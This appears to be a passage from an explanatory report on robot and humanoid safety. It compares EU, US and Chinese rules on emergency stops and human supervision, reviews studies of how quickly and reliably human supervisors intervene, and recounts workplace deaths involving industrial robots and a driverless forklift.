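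The Omnibus also appears to drop a duty that would have applied to companies using these robots. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission must carry over the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and in four other articles on quality management, records, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among them, and it would fit awkwardly into a law that mainly binds makers and sellers. Older workplace law still requires EU employers to train workers to use equipment safely, but it was not written with the supervision of AI in mind.

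### The United States puts the duty on employers

OSHA has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules that apply to employers, so a manufacturer can sell an industrial robot without OSHA's approval, and OSHA has no authority over a robot in a private home.

The broadest of these rules is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause doesn't mention emergency stops, automatic shutdown or human supervision. A separate rule on machine guarding requires protection from moving parts and lists electronic safety devices among the possible methods.

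The 1989 lockout standard is much more specific. It requires written procedures, training and yearly inspections for servicing machines, but it does not cover normal production, construction or farming. A robot that Noble Machines supplied to a building site would fall outside it, though the employer would still have the general duty.

The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, fills in many of the technical details. Its 2025 edition is the American version of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. After an accident, an employer who had ignored the standard would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

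The American approach is more flexible because a general duty can apply to a new kind of robot as soon as it is introduced. But inspectors often come after an injury, whereas a European maker has to deal with a missing emergency stop before the sale. European makers assess most of their own machines, though, so the difference in practice may be smaller than the written rules suggest.

### The standards stop at the factory door

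ISO 10218 has the most detailed rules for robot stops, and engineers use it with ISO 13855, which covers separation distances. If a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised, EU law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots and excludes consumer products, medical robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It would cover the example arm handing metal parts to a worker, but not the same arm handing coffee to café customers, even though they would know less about the arm than the worker did. The café's supplier could still use methods from the standard, but the standard's assumptions about trained adults would not hold there.

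ISO 13482, from 2014, covers some of the robots that ISO 10218 leaves out. It deals with personal-care robots of three types:

- mobile servants, which might fetch a cup;
- physical assistants, such as a powered frame that supports the legs;
- machines that carry people.

The 2014 edition excludes toys, medical devices, military robots, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. A home humanoid could count as a mobile servant. The standard would then cover it, but was not written for machines that fall over when their power goes off.

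The planned humanoid standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that have to balance themselves, whether on legs or wheels. ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers have to build their own safety cases from standards written mostly for machines that can stop by losing power. Because the new standard is for industrial robots, it won't by itself settle what a household humanoid should do when someone presses the emergency stop button.

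China, where Unitree and many other humanoid makers are based, has adopted earlier editions of ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 as national standards. In July 2024, a group of Shanghai industry organisations also published governance guidelines for humanoids. The guidelines call for risk warnings, emergency response systems and user training, but they are voluntary and much less specific than the European clauses. China does not appear to have a binding national rule on how a humanoid must stop or how many people must supervise it.

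### Exact rules for the button, few for the supervisor

The instruments differ most in what a company has to prove, and to whom:

| Instrument | Button | Automatic stop | Supervision | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (EU) | Required, with two exceptions; separate rules for driving | Guards or protective devices; enclosed zone, detection or both for autonomous mobile machines | Remote supervisory function where relevant | Maker's risk assessment; outside assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
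| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | None specified | People able to understand, override and interrupt the system | Assessment before sale |
| OSHA's rules (US) | No robot-specific rule | Guarding, with electronic devices as one option | Training and yearly inspections for lockout | None before sale |
| ISO 10218 | Required, level c by default | Level d by default for protective stops | No staffing ratio | Risk assessment, tests and calculations |
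| ISO 13482 | Reliability depends on the type of robot | Reliability depends on the type of robot | No staffing ratio | Risk assessment and tests |
| Shanghai guidelines | Emergency response in general terms | None specified | Training for users | None |

An inspector can check whether an emergency stop button meets the rules with a tape measure and a stopwatch. But none of these laws and standards limits how many robots one person may supervise, how long that person may take to respond or how long a shift may last. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for biometric identification, where at least two must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

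The Machinery Regulation has no direct rule on the supervisor's attention. The closest provision, in its section on ergonomics, is that makers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is good advice, and it fits a system that alerts the supervisor instead of requiring constant watching. But the regulation binds the maker, while the employer decides how many robots each supervisor looks after. The regulation also prohibits the machine from running while the supervisory function is inactive, but that function can be active even when nobody is looking at the screen.

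The number of robots per supervisor matters even if every supervisor is fully alert. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one person supervises 40 robots, each robot needs help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. The supervisor would be busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If the requests came at random, about two-thirds would arrive while the supervisor was helping another robot, and the average wait would be around two minutes. With 50 robots, it would be about five minutes. A company could therefore meet every clause on the supervisory function and still leave a robot waiting in a doorway, or holding a person's sleeve, for several minutes.

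Regulators could require the company that runs the robots to set a maximum response time for each kind of alert, and to show from its own records that its staff meet these limits. Authorities could check this almost as easily as they could measure the height of an emergency stop button. A single legal ratio of staff to robots would be too crude, because forty slow floor cleaners may need less help than two humanoids.

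## How well do human supervisors notice danger and step in?

When a technician programs a robot arm at close range, the arm usually moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. If the technician takes one second to notice a fault and press the stop button, the arm travels up to a quarter of a metre before it starts to brake. At two metres per second, it would travel two metres. People expecting a fault can react in well under a second, but people can also hesitate for ten seconds while watching a robot closely, or miss the danger altogether.

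Nearly all the measurements come from laboratories and simulators. They can show what slows people down, but not how often factory supervisors miss a danger, because factories have no record of dangers that nobody noticed.

### How fast people react to an unexpected movement

*Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) calculates the total stopping time by adding the times for perception, decision, hand movement, the controller and braking.

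*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) measured the reaction times of nine men aged 20 to 60. Each man watched a robot arm move back and forth between two points 20 to 30 times. On three of those movements the arm went past its target, and he had to hit a large button.

| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Distance past the target |
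|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted sooner to the faster arm, probably because its overshoot was easier to see, so tripling the speed less than doubled the distance it travelled. But there is a limit to how quickly people can react. Even if someone reacted in 0.25 seconds, an arm moving at two metres per second would travel half a metre in that time.

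These times are close to the best possible, because the men had practised, knew what kind of fault to expect, and met it about once in every eight movements. A 1984 Japanese experiment described by Helander and colleagues came closer to testing reactions to a real surprise. Participants pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop.

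Slow reactions matter more than the average. A technician programming a robot may have their face only 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm. The reaction time two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds, during which an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second would travel about 20 centimetres. At 25 centimetres per second, it would travel about 35 centimetres and hit them. Helander and colleagues call the limit of 25 centimetres per second "clearly arbitrary".

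Two standard deviations may also be less cautious than it sounds. If reaction times followed a bell curve with this average and spread, more than one in ten would be negative, with people pressing stop before the robot moved. The real distribution must have been lopsided, probably with a long tail of slow reactions. The calculation also leaves out the arm's braking time.

Reaching for the stop button takes up little of the total time a person needs to respond to a fault. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested 12 men with two button sizes in ten positions on a hand-held control panel. Once they had noticed the fault, moving a hand to the button and pressing it took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, and was fastest with a one-inch button on the front. At programming speed, the robot travels about one and a half centimetres further with the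 worst arrangement than with the best. The best arrangement is worth using because it costs almost nothing, but it doesn't help a technician who hasn't noticed the fault.

An enabling device removes most of this hand movement. Its three-position design has some experimental support. *Operation of enabling switches* quotes a note in the US robot standard that mentions tests showing that people in an emergency may either let go or hold on tighter. The technician still has to notice the robot's movement or be startled by it.

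### What makes the movement harder to notice

People are slower to stop a robot when they are working on something else. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) gave five students and four industrial workers a task while they monitored a robot. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when the task was more demanding, when the arm moved faster or when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled further in dim light of 10 lux, especially when it moved fast. Extra light above 100 lux made no difference.

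Beauchamp recommends a limit of 17 centimetres per second for people working close to a robot that has no enabling device. The limit depends on the assumption that nobody comes within 20 to 30 centimetres of the robot. Good lighting is easier to justify, because it takes no time away from production.

A robot arm can kill someone even when it moves slowly. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* points out that a robot could fatally crush a technician against a fixed object, and that slow speed helps only if the technician has time to press stop. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) adds that people who are busy programming or repairing a robot may not notice the unexpected movement. A lower speed gives a distracted technician more time to react, but they may not use it. This is a strong argument for sensors that stop the arm automatically.

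People may also feel uneasy about a fast robot without changing what they do. *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports on 56 people who worked beside a robot arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but speed had less effect on their behaviour and performance. The virtual arm could not hurt them, so people might keep further away from a real one. Even so, relying on their natural caution would be unwise.

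Research on reaction times is limited. In *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995) found only 11 studies of how people perform around robots. The experiments by Helander and colleagues, by Beauchamp and by Collins had 30 participants in total, and all 21 in the Helander and Collins experiments were men. These experiments are good enough to show that a speed limit of 25 centimetres per second leaves little margin, but too small to establish how slowly the slowest one in a thousand workers would react.

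### Deciding whether to press the button

Somebody who has seen an odd movement still has to decide whether it is dangerous. Helander and colleagues suggest modelling this decision with *signal detection theory*, which treats it as a bet under uncertainty. In its standard form, the theory sets a threshold for pressing the button:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × g

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the loss from a needless stop divided by the loss from missing a danger. The person should press when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

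Suppose one movement in a thousand is dangerous, and missing it is 100,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. Then β is about 0.01, and the person should press on a faint suspicion, even if a safe movement is nearly 100 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce what they see.

Helander and colleagues note that people in several studies chose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. They describe this with a second formula, x = m × β + (1 − m), where x is the threshold people use and m reflects how cautious they are about departing from a neutral threshold, from 0 for extreme caution to 1 for none. With m at 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, so the person waits for roughly 50 times as much evidence as they should.

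Managers affect this threshold too, because a worker who expects trouble for stopping the production line will see a needless stop as worse. Helander and colleagues did not test this part of their model.

### Two people whose only job was to hold the button

A person can hesitate even with a hand over an emergency stop button. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of workshops in which professional dancers improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Two team members each held the emergency stop for one arm and had to watch that arm closely.

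In one incident, someone replayed a recording on the wrong robot arm while the team was testing a movement. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside the arm, with her prostheses off. The arm began to move unexpectedly. The dancer drew in her arms and glanced at the button holder, and the person at the software console made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. About seven seconds later the robot arm turned quickly towards the dancer's legs. The button holder pressed the button roughly two seconds after that, when the robot arm was close to her thigh.

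Benford and colleagues estimate that the period of growing unease lasted ten seconds. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second could cover two and a half metres in that time. The button holder was attentive and had her hand in position, so almost all the delay came from deciding. She said afterwards that she had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly and had worried about stopping a dancer who was enjoying herself.

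In another dance, a robot arm brushed against a dancer's back. The person holding the emergency stop button was visibly distressed and her hand hovered over it, but she didn't press it because she thought, apparently correctly, that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. Someone unfamiliar with the dancer's style would have had little chance of telling that the risk was deliberate.

The team discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button. A robotics expert may recognise sooner that the arm is doing something wrong, and a dancer that a colleague is taking a risk unintentionally. Both can have a button, since several buttons can stop the same arm. But each may wait for the other to act, so the team should agree beforehand that either can stop the arm without consulting anyone.

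It would also help to agree that a worried noise is enough reason to stop. Three people showed signs of concern before the arm turned, and stopping then would have delayed the rehearsal by a few minutes. The incident shows that hesitation can last far longer than the reaction times measured in experiments, because participants in those experiments knew that pressing the button was the right response. A single incident can't show how often button holders hesitate.

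### Attention over a long watch

A supervisor may have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. His participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

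Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at seeing the signal, or they may see it just as well but need more evidence before they respond. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many experiments cannot separate these explanations, because participants give so few false alarms that a change in how much evidence they need is hard to detect. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani reported evidence in 2021 for both explanations and for occasional lapses when people weren't paying attention at all.

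The remedy depends on the cause. If supervisors set too high a threshold for stopping the robot, managers can encourage them to stop it more readily. Encouragement won't help much if their minds have wandered, in which case they need an alarm or a break.

People also monitor less carefully when automation has worked well for a long time. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had participants carry out simulated flight tasks by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. People monitored the system well when that was their only task.

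Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove that a supervisor was careless. A person with three tasks has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at a system that seldom fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. This is a good reason not to blame the supervisor, but if sensible monitoring still misses rare failures, telling people to be more careful will not solve the problem. The test driver in a fatal Uber crash in 2018 was looking at her phone, but a more conscientious driver might still have been looking elsewhere at the wrong moment.

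### People missed more errors by the worse robot

One experiment with a physical robot found almost the opposite of over-reliance. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Participants believed that successful attempts would earn them more money and that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. Without help, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the others.

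| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and so miss more of its mistakes. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard, and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm moved by the most efficient route, people corrected the competent robot with about 14% of its path left, and the weak one with less than 5% left.

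Tiredness was probably not the main reason. The weak robot may have tired participants more, since it needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16, but they missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. The session therefore showed no decline like the one Mackworth found, perhaps because something went wrong every minute or so and kept people involved.

The experiment can't rule out over-reliance in workplaces, because even the competent robot failed a quarter of the time. A factory would not keep a robot that failed so often, and a supervisor whose robot fails once a month has much more reason to stop watching.

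Wang and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's silence is a less reliable sign of success with a competent robot than with a weak one. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, against 4.1% of the weak robot's. These figures do not fit the rates in the table. By those rates, supervisors missed 11.3% of the weak robot's 48 failures, or about five. That is roughly a quarter of its 21 or so uncorrected attempts. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%. If the rates in the table are right, a company should be much more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot often fails.

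### Does experience help?

Experienced supervisors tend to intervene later, and whether this is good depends on the danger. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced users) supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. In each of four missions, the robot ran into trouble at a planned point, such as a dead end or a steep slope, and participants could step in once by marking a place for it to go. A simulation then calculated how much more of the tunnels the robot would have explored.

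Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall, while experienced users gave it time to free itself. The robot explored more after help from experienced and intermediate users than it did alone. After help from novices, the improvement was not statistically significant, and some novices made matters worse. In one mission, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into a narrow tunnel where it was likely to get stuck.

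In another mission, the robot did better without human help. It had chosen a long tunnel that it had already explored instead of a short new one. It wasn't stuck, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, intermediate users at 4.2 and experienced users at 6.8. Only 19 people answered this question, but a company would be unwise to choose supervisors by how confident they seem.

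The differences between groups are less certain than they appear from the statistics. Jiang and colleagues appear to have treated all 108 missions as independent, although each person completed four, and the experienced group had only five members. The task also favored waiting, because pausing for ten seconds while a robot is stuck in an empty tunnel only delays the mission a little. Stepping in early, as the novices tended to do, is better if the example arm has caught a worker's sleeve.

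Companies should therefore train people separately for these two jobs. A supervisor who helps robots out of difficulty needs to know which problems the robot can solve alone, which takes practice with that robot. Someone who holds an emergency stop needs to learn to press it early and not to regret a false alarm.

### Clearer movements, drills and shorter watches

A robot could make its supervisor's job easier by showing sooner where it is going. *But where are you going* describes *legible motion*, in which a robot heading for one of two places veers towards its destination earlier than it needs to. The most efficient path might leave its destination unclear until late in the movement.

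Wang and colleagues compared legible, efficient and deliberately misleading movements, and found no significant difference in how accurately people judged when to step in. With only ten people in each combination of movement and competence, they could have missed a modest benefit from legible movement. The task may also have hidden a benefit, because people typically waited about 14 seconds before correcting the arm, which gave them plenty of time to work out its destination without an earlier clue. Legible movement might help more with a fast robot.

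A movement's legibility also depends on who is watching. A worker who knows the robot's task can interpret a small shift that means nothing to a visitor. Legible motion can show only the robot's goal, and the dancers' robot arm had no destination when it replayed the wrong recording.

Benford and colleagues suggest that a robot near one of its limits should resist or give some other cue before it freezes. Their dancers kept triggering the arm's automatic stop because nothing warned them they were near its speed limit. A gradual increase in resistance would let people learn the limit by feel, though a designer would have to make sure the resistance never delayed the stop.

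The button holder had the right button under her hand but wasn't sure she had pressed it. Drills on the real button would address that doubt by teaching people how far it travels and what the robot does afterwards. Crews have to press the button in planned tests anyway, so each test can also be a drill for whoever works nearest to the button. Helander and colleagues and Collins both had participants practise before measuring them, so their times are for people who had just practised. None of their experiments compared people with and without practice, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

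Mackworth's work is still the best evidence for rotating supervisors. When his participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline as it did in an unbroken two-hour watch. A factory could have two people swap between watching robots and other work every half hour. They should not swap in the middle of a difficult operation, because the person who takes over has to find out what each robot is doing. No one has established that half an hour is the right interval for supervising robots. A supervisor who answers several requests an hour may stay alert for much longer than someone watching a blank dial.

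### Robots that ask for help

A supervisor doesn't have to notice a problem if the robot reports it. In the tunnel study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help a robot that asked, and most preferred being asked over deciding for themselves. The preference seemed strongest among novices, although the difference between groups was not significant. Jiang and colleagues asked only about preferences and did not test whether requests led to better decisions.

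A robot that asks too often becomes a burden, and one that asks too seldom gets into trouble. ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to balance the two. It belongs to a family of methods in which a robot learns from demonstrations and later from a person's corrections. Its request for help works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a budget, for example that a person should control the robot for 10% of the time.
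2. Several neural networks, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, each propose the next movement. If their proposals differ a lot, the situation is probably *novel*, meaning that the demonstrations contained little like it.
3. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its present position. If the chance is low, the situation is *risky*, even if it is familiar.
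4. The robot asks for help when either score passes a threshold. The program keeps adjusting the thresholds to recent scores so that the requests stay close to the budget.
5. The person steers until the robot's own proposals agree with theirs and the risk has fallen well below the threshold. The gap keeps control from switching back and forth every few seconds.

Checking for both novelty and risk makes sense because a robot may have seen many demonstrations of threading a cable through a hole and still be about to miss it. Hoque and colleagues tried the method in simulation and on a physical robot that routed a cable. They also had ten people look after three simulated robots while playing a concentration game. Both the people and the robots performed better than with the rival methods, which suggests that well-timed requests save attention, at least on this small scale.

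The budget is a safety weakness. If the lighting in a factory fails and 30% of a robot's situations become risky, a robot that keeps to a 10% budget raises its thresholds and handles many of those situations without human help. *Physical AI* notes more generally that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A budget is fine for questions about how to grip a cable, but protective stops should never count against it.

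Later work has extended the idea to larger groups and to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Fleet-DAgger (2022), from many of the same researchers, decides which robots in a large fleet should get the attention of a few people. KnowNo (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, uses a language model to propose several possible actions, then discards the unlikely ones. If more than one action remains, the robot asks a person. For example, a robot told to "put the bowl in the microwave" should ask which bowl if there are two. The threshold for discarding actions is set on example tasks so that the correct action stays on the list in a chosen share of cases, but this statistical guarantee holds only if the real tasks resemble the examples.

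With all these methods, the robot asks for help only if its software detects a problem, and the monitors that stop a robot automatically have the same limitation. The tunnel robot that chose the long way round was moving normally, and the dancers' arm was following its recording exactly, so neither might have asked for help. If supervisors expect a request whenever there is trouble, they may check on the robot even less often, and problems that produce no request will last longer.

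### How many robots can one person supervise?

The usual starting point is a measure called *fan-out*, which researchers such as Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed for people who control several robots. If a robot can work alone for a time NT and then needs a person's attention for a time IT, one person can serve at most:

N = NT / IT + 1

If each robot works for two hours between requests and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 61. But a supervisor with 61 such robots would be busy every minute of the shift, and could keep up only if the requests never overlapped. Requests that arrive at random would queue, as the earlier example of 40 robots showed.

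A company that cares about safety should first decide how often the supervisor can acceptably be busy when a robot requests help. If the supervisor must be free for nine out of ten requests, one person can look after only about seven of these robots. This assumes that the supervisor understands each problem at once. If working out what has happened from the cameras takes another two minutes, the number falls to about four.

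The limit is lower still when the supervisor has to spot problems without a request for help. A supervisor who checks ten camera feeds in turn, for three seconds each, leaves every robot unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second would travel 27 metres in that time. Checking feeds in turn is too slow to prevent a collision at any realistic number of robots per person.

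Giving each supervisor fewer robots shortens the wait for a response but leaves longer periods when nothing happens. A person supervising one very reliable robot may be more likely to lose focus than someone who supervises six and answers a request every 20 minutes. The spare time is useful only if the supervisor uses it for work that keeps their attention on the robots, such as reviewing recent stops or running a drill.

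## What do records of robot injuries and deaths show?

Most workers killed by robots in the United States had approached the robot to fix a problem, such as a jam or a dirty sensor. The robot may look switched off while they work within its reach. If it then moves, an emergency stop button is little help because the worker is too close to react in time.

### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. This is the main American count, and it comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research institute for workplace safety. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to confirm that a robot had played a part.

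Of these, 34 involved stationary robots and 7 involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of those specify the task, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs account for between half and about four-fifths of the maintenance deaths, depending on what the other seven workers were doing.

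Layne doesn't report how many of the 41 deaths involved a moving robot striking a worker during maintenance. There must be at least 15, because the two groups of 32 and 24 deaths add up to 56, which is 15 more than the total.

The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. So the risk per robot probably fell, although the count doesn't include how many robots American companies used or how long people spent near them.

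Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions from the first half of the period and 73% of those from the second. The later descriptions are also more detailed, which may be the only reason for the rise. If so, 73% is probably closer to the true share for the whole period. Layne also thinks the count of 41 is too low, because a keyword search misses cases where the description calls the robot something else.

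### Why lockout fits these deaths better than a button

A jammed robot often stops and waits. Its program may continue as soon as a sensor registers that the part is in place or the path is clear. A worker who pulls out the stuck part or wipes the sensor can therefore restart the robot while their head or hands are in its path.

A robot arm moving at two metres per second reaches a worker 30 centimetres away in 0.15 seconds, which is shorter than the fastest average reaction time Helander and colleagues measured, about 0.25 seconds. Pressing the emergency stop before entering the robot's work area would give some protection, but somebody else could reset it.

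Lockout, in which a worker puts a personal lock on a robot's power switch, can prevent anyone from starting the robot while that worker is within its reach. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes four earlier deaths in Japan. In one, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was within its reach, and it pushed the colleague into a fixture. A personal lock on the power switch would have prevented that. In another, a man restarted a robot before he was completely out of the way, and it crushed him against a machine. A lock would probably have saved him too, provided he had to leave the danger area to remove it.

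A lockout has to cover every machine that can reach the worker. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports that Wanda Holbrook was inspecting a faulty section of machinery at a Michigan plant when a different robot struck her in the head and killed her. Her widower alleged in a lawsuit that this robot should never have been able to enter the area where she was working. If so, locking out only the machine she was inspecting would not have protected her.

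Lockout also can't be used during repairs that require the robot to move. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots, and the way these workers died supports that recommendation. Comparing factories that always lock out their robots with factories that often don't would provide stronger evidence, because it would show how many deaths lockout prevents in practice.

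*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven patterns. One is unexpected activation, and others include faulty commands and failures in sensors or communication.

### Michigan, 1979: a robot that kept working

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, became the first person recorded as killed by a robot in the United States. At his plant, robotic vehicles fetched parts from the shelves of a tall storage system. Williams went into the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the appeal judge Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*. The robot kept working, and Layne reports that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes.

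The vehicle came from behind, so Williams probably had no chance to notice the danger or press a button. His family claimed that the robot made no warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. His colleagues didn't notice the danger either, and the robot apparently had nothing to detect the collision and stop the machine.

A faster response might not have saved him, since he died instantly from a blow to the head, according to the Computer History Museum. But it would still have mattered to anyone who went in to look for him, because the robot was still moving.

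The chance to prevent Williams's death came before he entered the storage area. According to the state supreme court's ruling in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), Litton, which built the system, claimed that Ford had promised to keep people out of the area unless the lockout was on. Litton also alleged that the lockout was off when Williams went in. The courts never decided whether this was true, because they had other grounds for rejecting Litton's attempt to recover money from Ford.

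A jury found Litton negligent and awarded the family $10 million, but the parties later settled for less and Litton admitted no fault. Even if Litton's account of the lockout is right, a person could walk in while the system was running. With an interlocked door that cut the power when opened, safety would have depended less on Ford's promise.

### A die-casting plant, 1984: a robot that stalled and kept pushing

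In July 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting plant, and he died five days later. He had 15 years of experience and had finished a week-long course with the robot's manufacturer three weeks earlier. Sanderson and colleagues investigated the death for NIOSH.

The robot took castings out of one machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a press, in a cycle of about a minute. Two horizontal rails and an interlocked gate were supposed to keep people away from it. But there were gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres between the rails and the neighbouring machines, and anyone could climb over or through the rails.

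The operator went into the robot's work area with an air hose while the robot was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot swung round and fatally pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to restrain the arm if it moved erratically.

The operator of the next machine couldn't see him there, but went to look after hearing the air hose hiss steadily for 10 to 15 minutes. The robot had stalled against the man's body and was still pressing on his chest because its program had not completed the movement. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with a teach pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing then freed him using a second pendant that someone had brought from another robot.

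Almost every step in getting the man from danger to safety went wrong, and his late release may have mattered most. The coroner saw no obvious crushing injuries, and X-rays showed no broken bones. The man died of brain damage after his heart and breathing had stopped. There was no autopsy, but he probably suffocated under the pressure, in which case an earlier release could have saved him.

It is less clear whether an emergency stop would have released him, because the robot had already stalled. Cutting power to a hydraulic robot may relieve the pressure or hold the arm in place, depending on the valves. Crews should therefore practise moving a robot off a trapped person, and keep a working control for this next to each robot.

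The operator's training and his co-workers had warned him not to go in, so Sanderson and colleagues suggest that his own behaviour may have been the main cause. This puts too much weight on the warnings, because co-workers had seen him inside the running robot's reach before, and the company therefore had reason to know that the rails weren't keeping him out. It didn't replace them with a fence that covered the gaps until after he died.

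The investigators' technical recommendations are better. They advise against safety poles, recommend arranging workstations so that colleagues can see one another, and suggest software that reverses the robot when it meets an unexpected obstruction. One American robot maker had already developed such a system.

### Washington State, 2015: an automatic stop that ended too soon

In 2015, a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company detected something in its path, stopped and sounded an alarm. A 45-year-old warehouse coordinator went over to it. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigators think he pulled away a piece of plastic caught on the forks. With the obstruction gone, the forklift restarted automatically, and its raised forks came down and crushed him.

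The automatic stop had worked and a person had soon come to help, but the assumption that the halted vehicle was safe to touch was wrong. The man was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the area the sensors covered.

The manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction. Doing so would have prevented the automatic restart and could have saved a life without requiring quick reactions. But the instructions rely on a worker remembering that a stationary vehicle may move again, and the warehouse probably had many harmless automatic restarts for each dangerous one. A vehicle whose sensors can't detect objects under its forks should require a manual restart after every obstruction, even if this takes more time.

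The operator of a remote-controlled demolition robot was injured after a similar oversight. He wore the controls at his waist and bumped them against the machine while moving a power cable, and the machine pinned him against a wall. Schoonover and colleagues note that it was not in emergency stop mode.

### Injuries far outnumber deaths

Deaths are rare enough that a few unusual cases can change the overall pattern, so injury counts are also useful. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counts insurance claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* gives the number of reported accidents that injured robot operators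 in Korea.

| Count | Place and period | What it includes | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Parts of the United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | about 10 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 54 |
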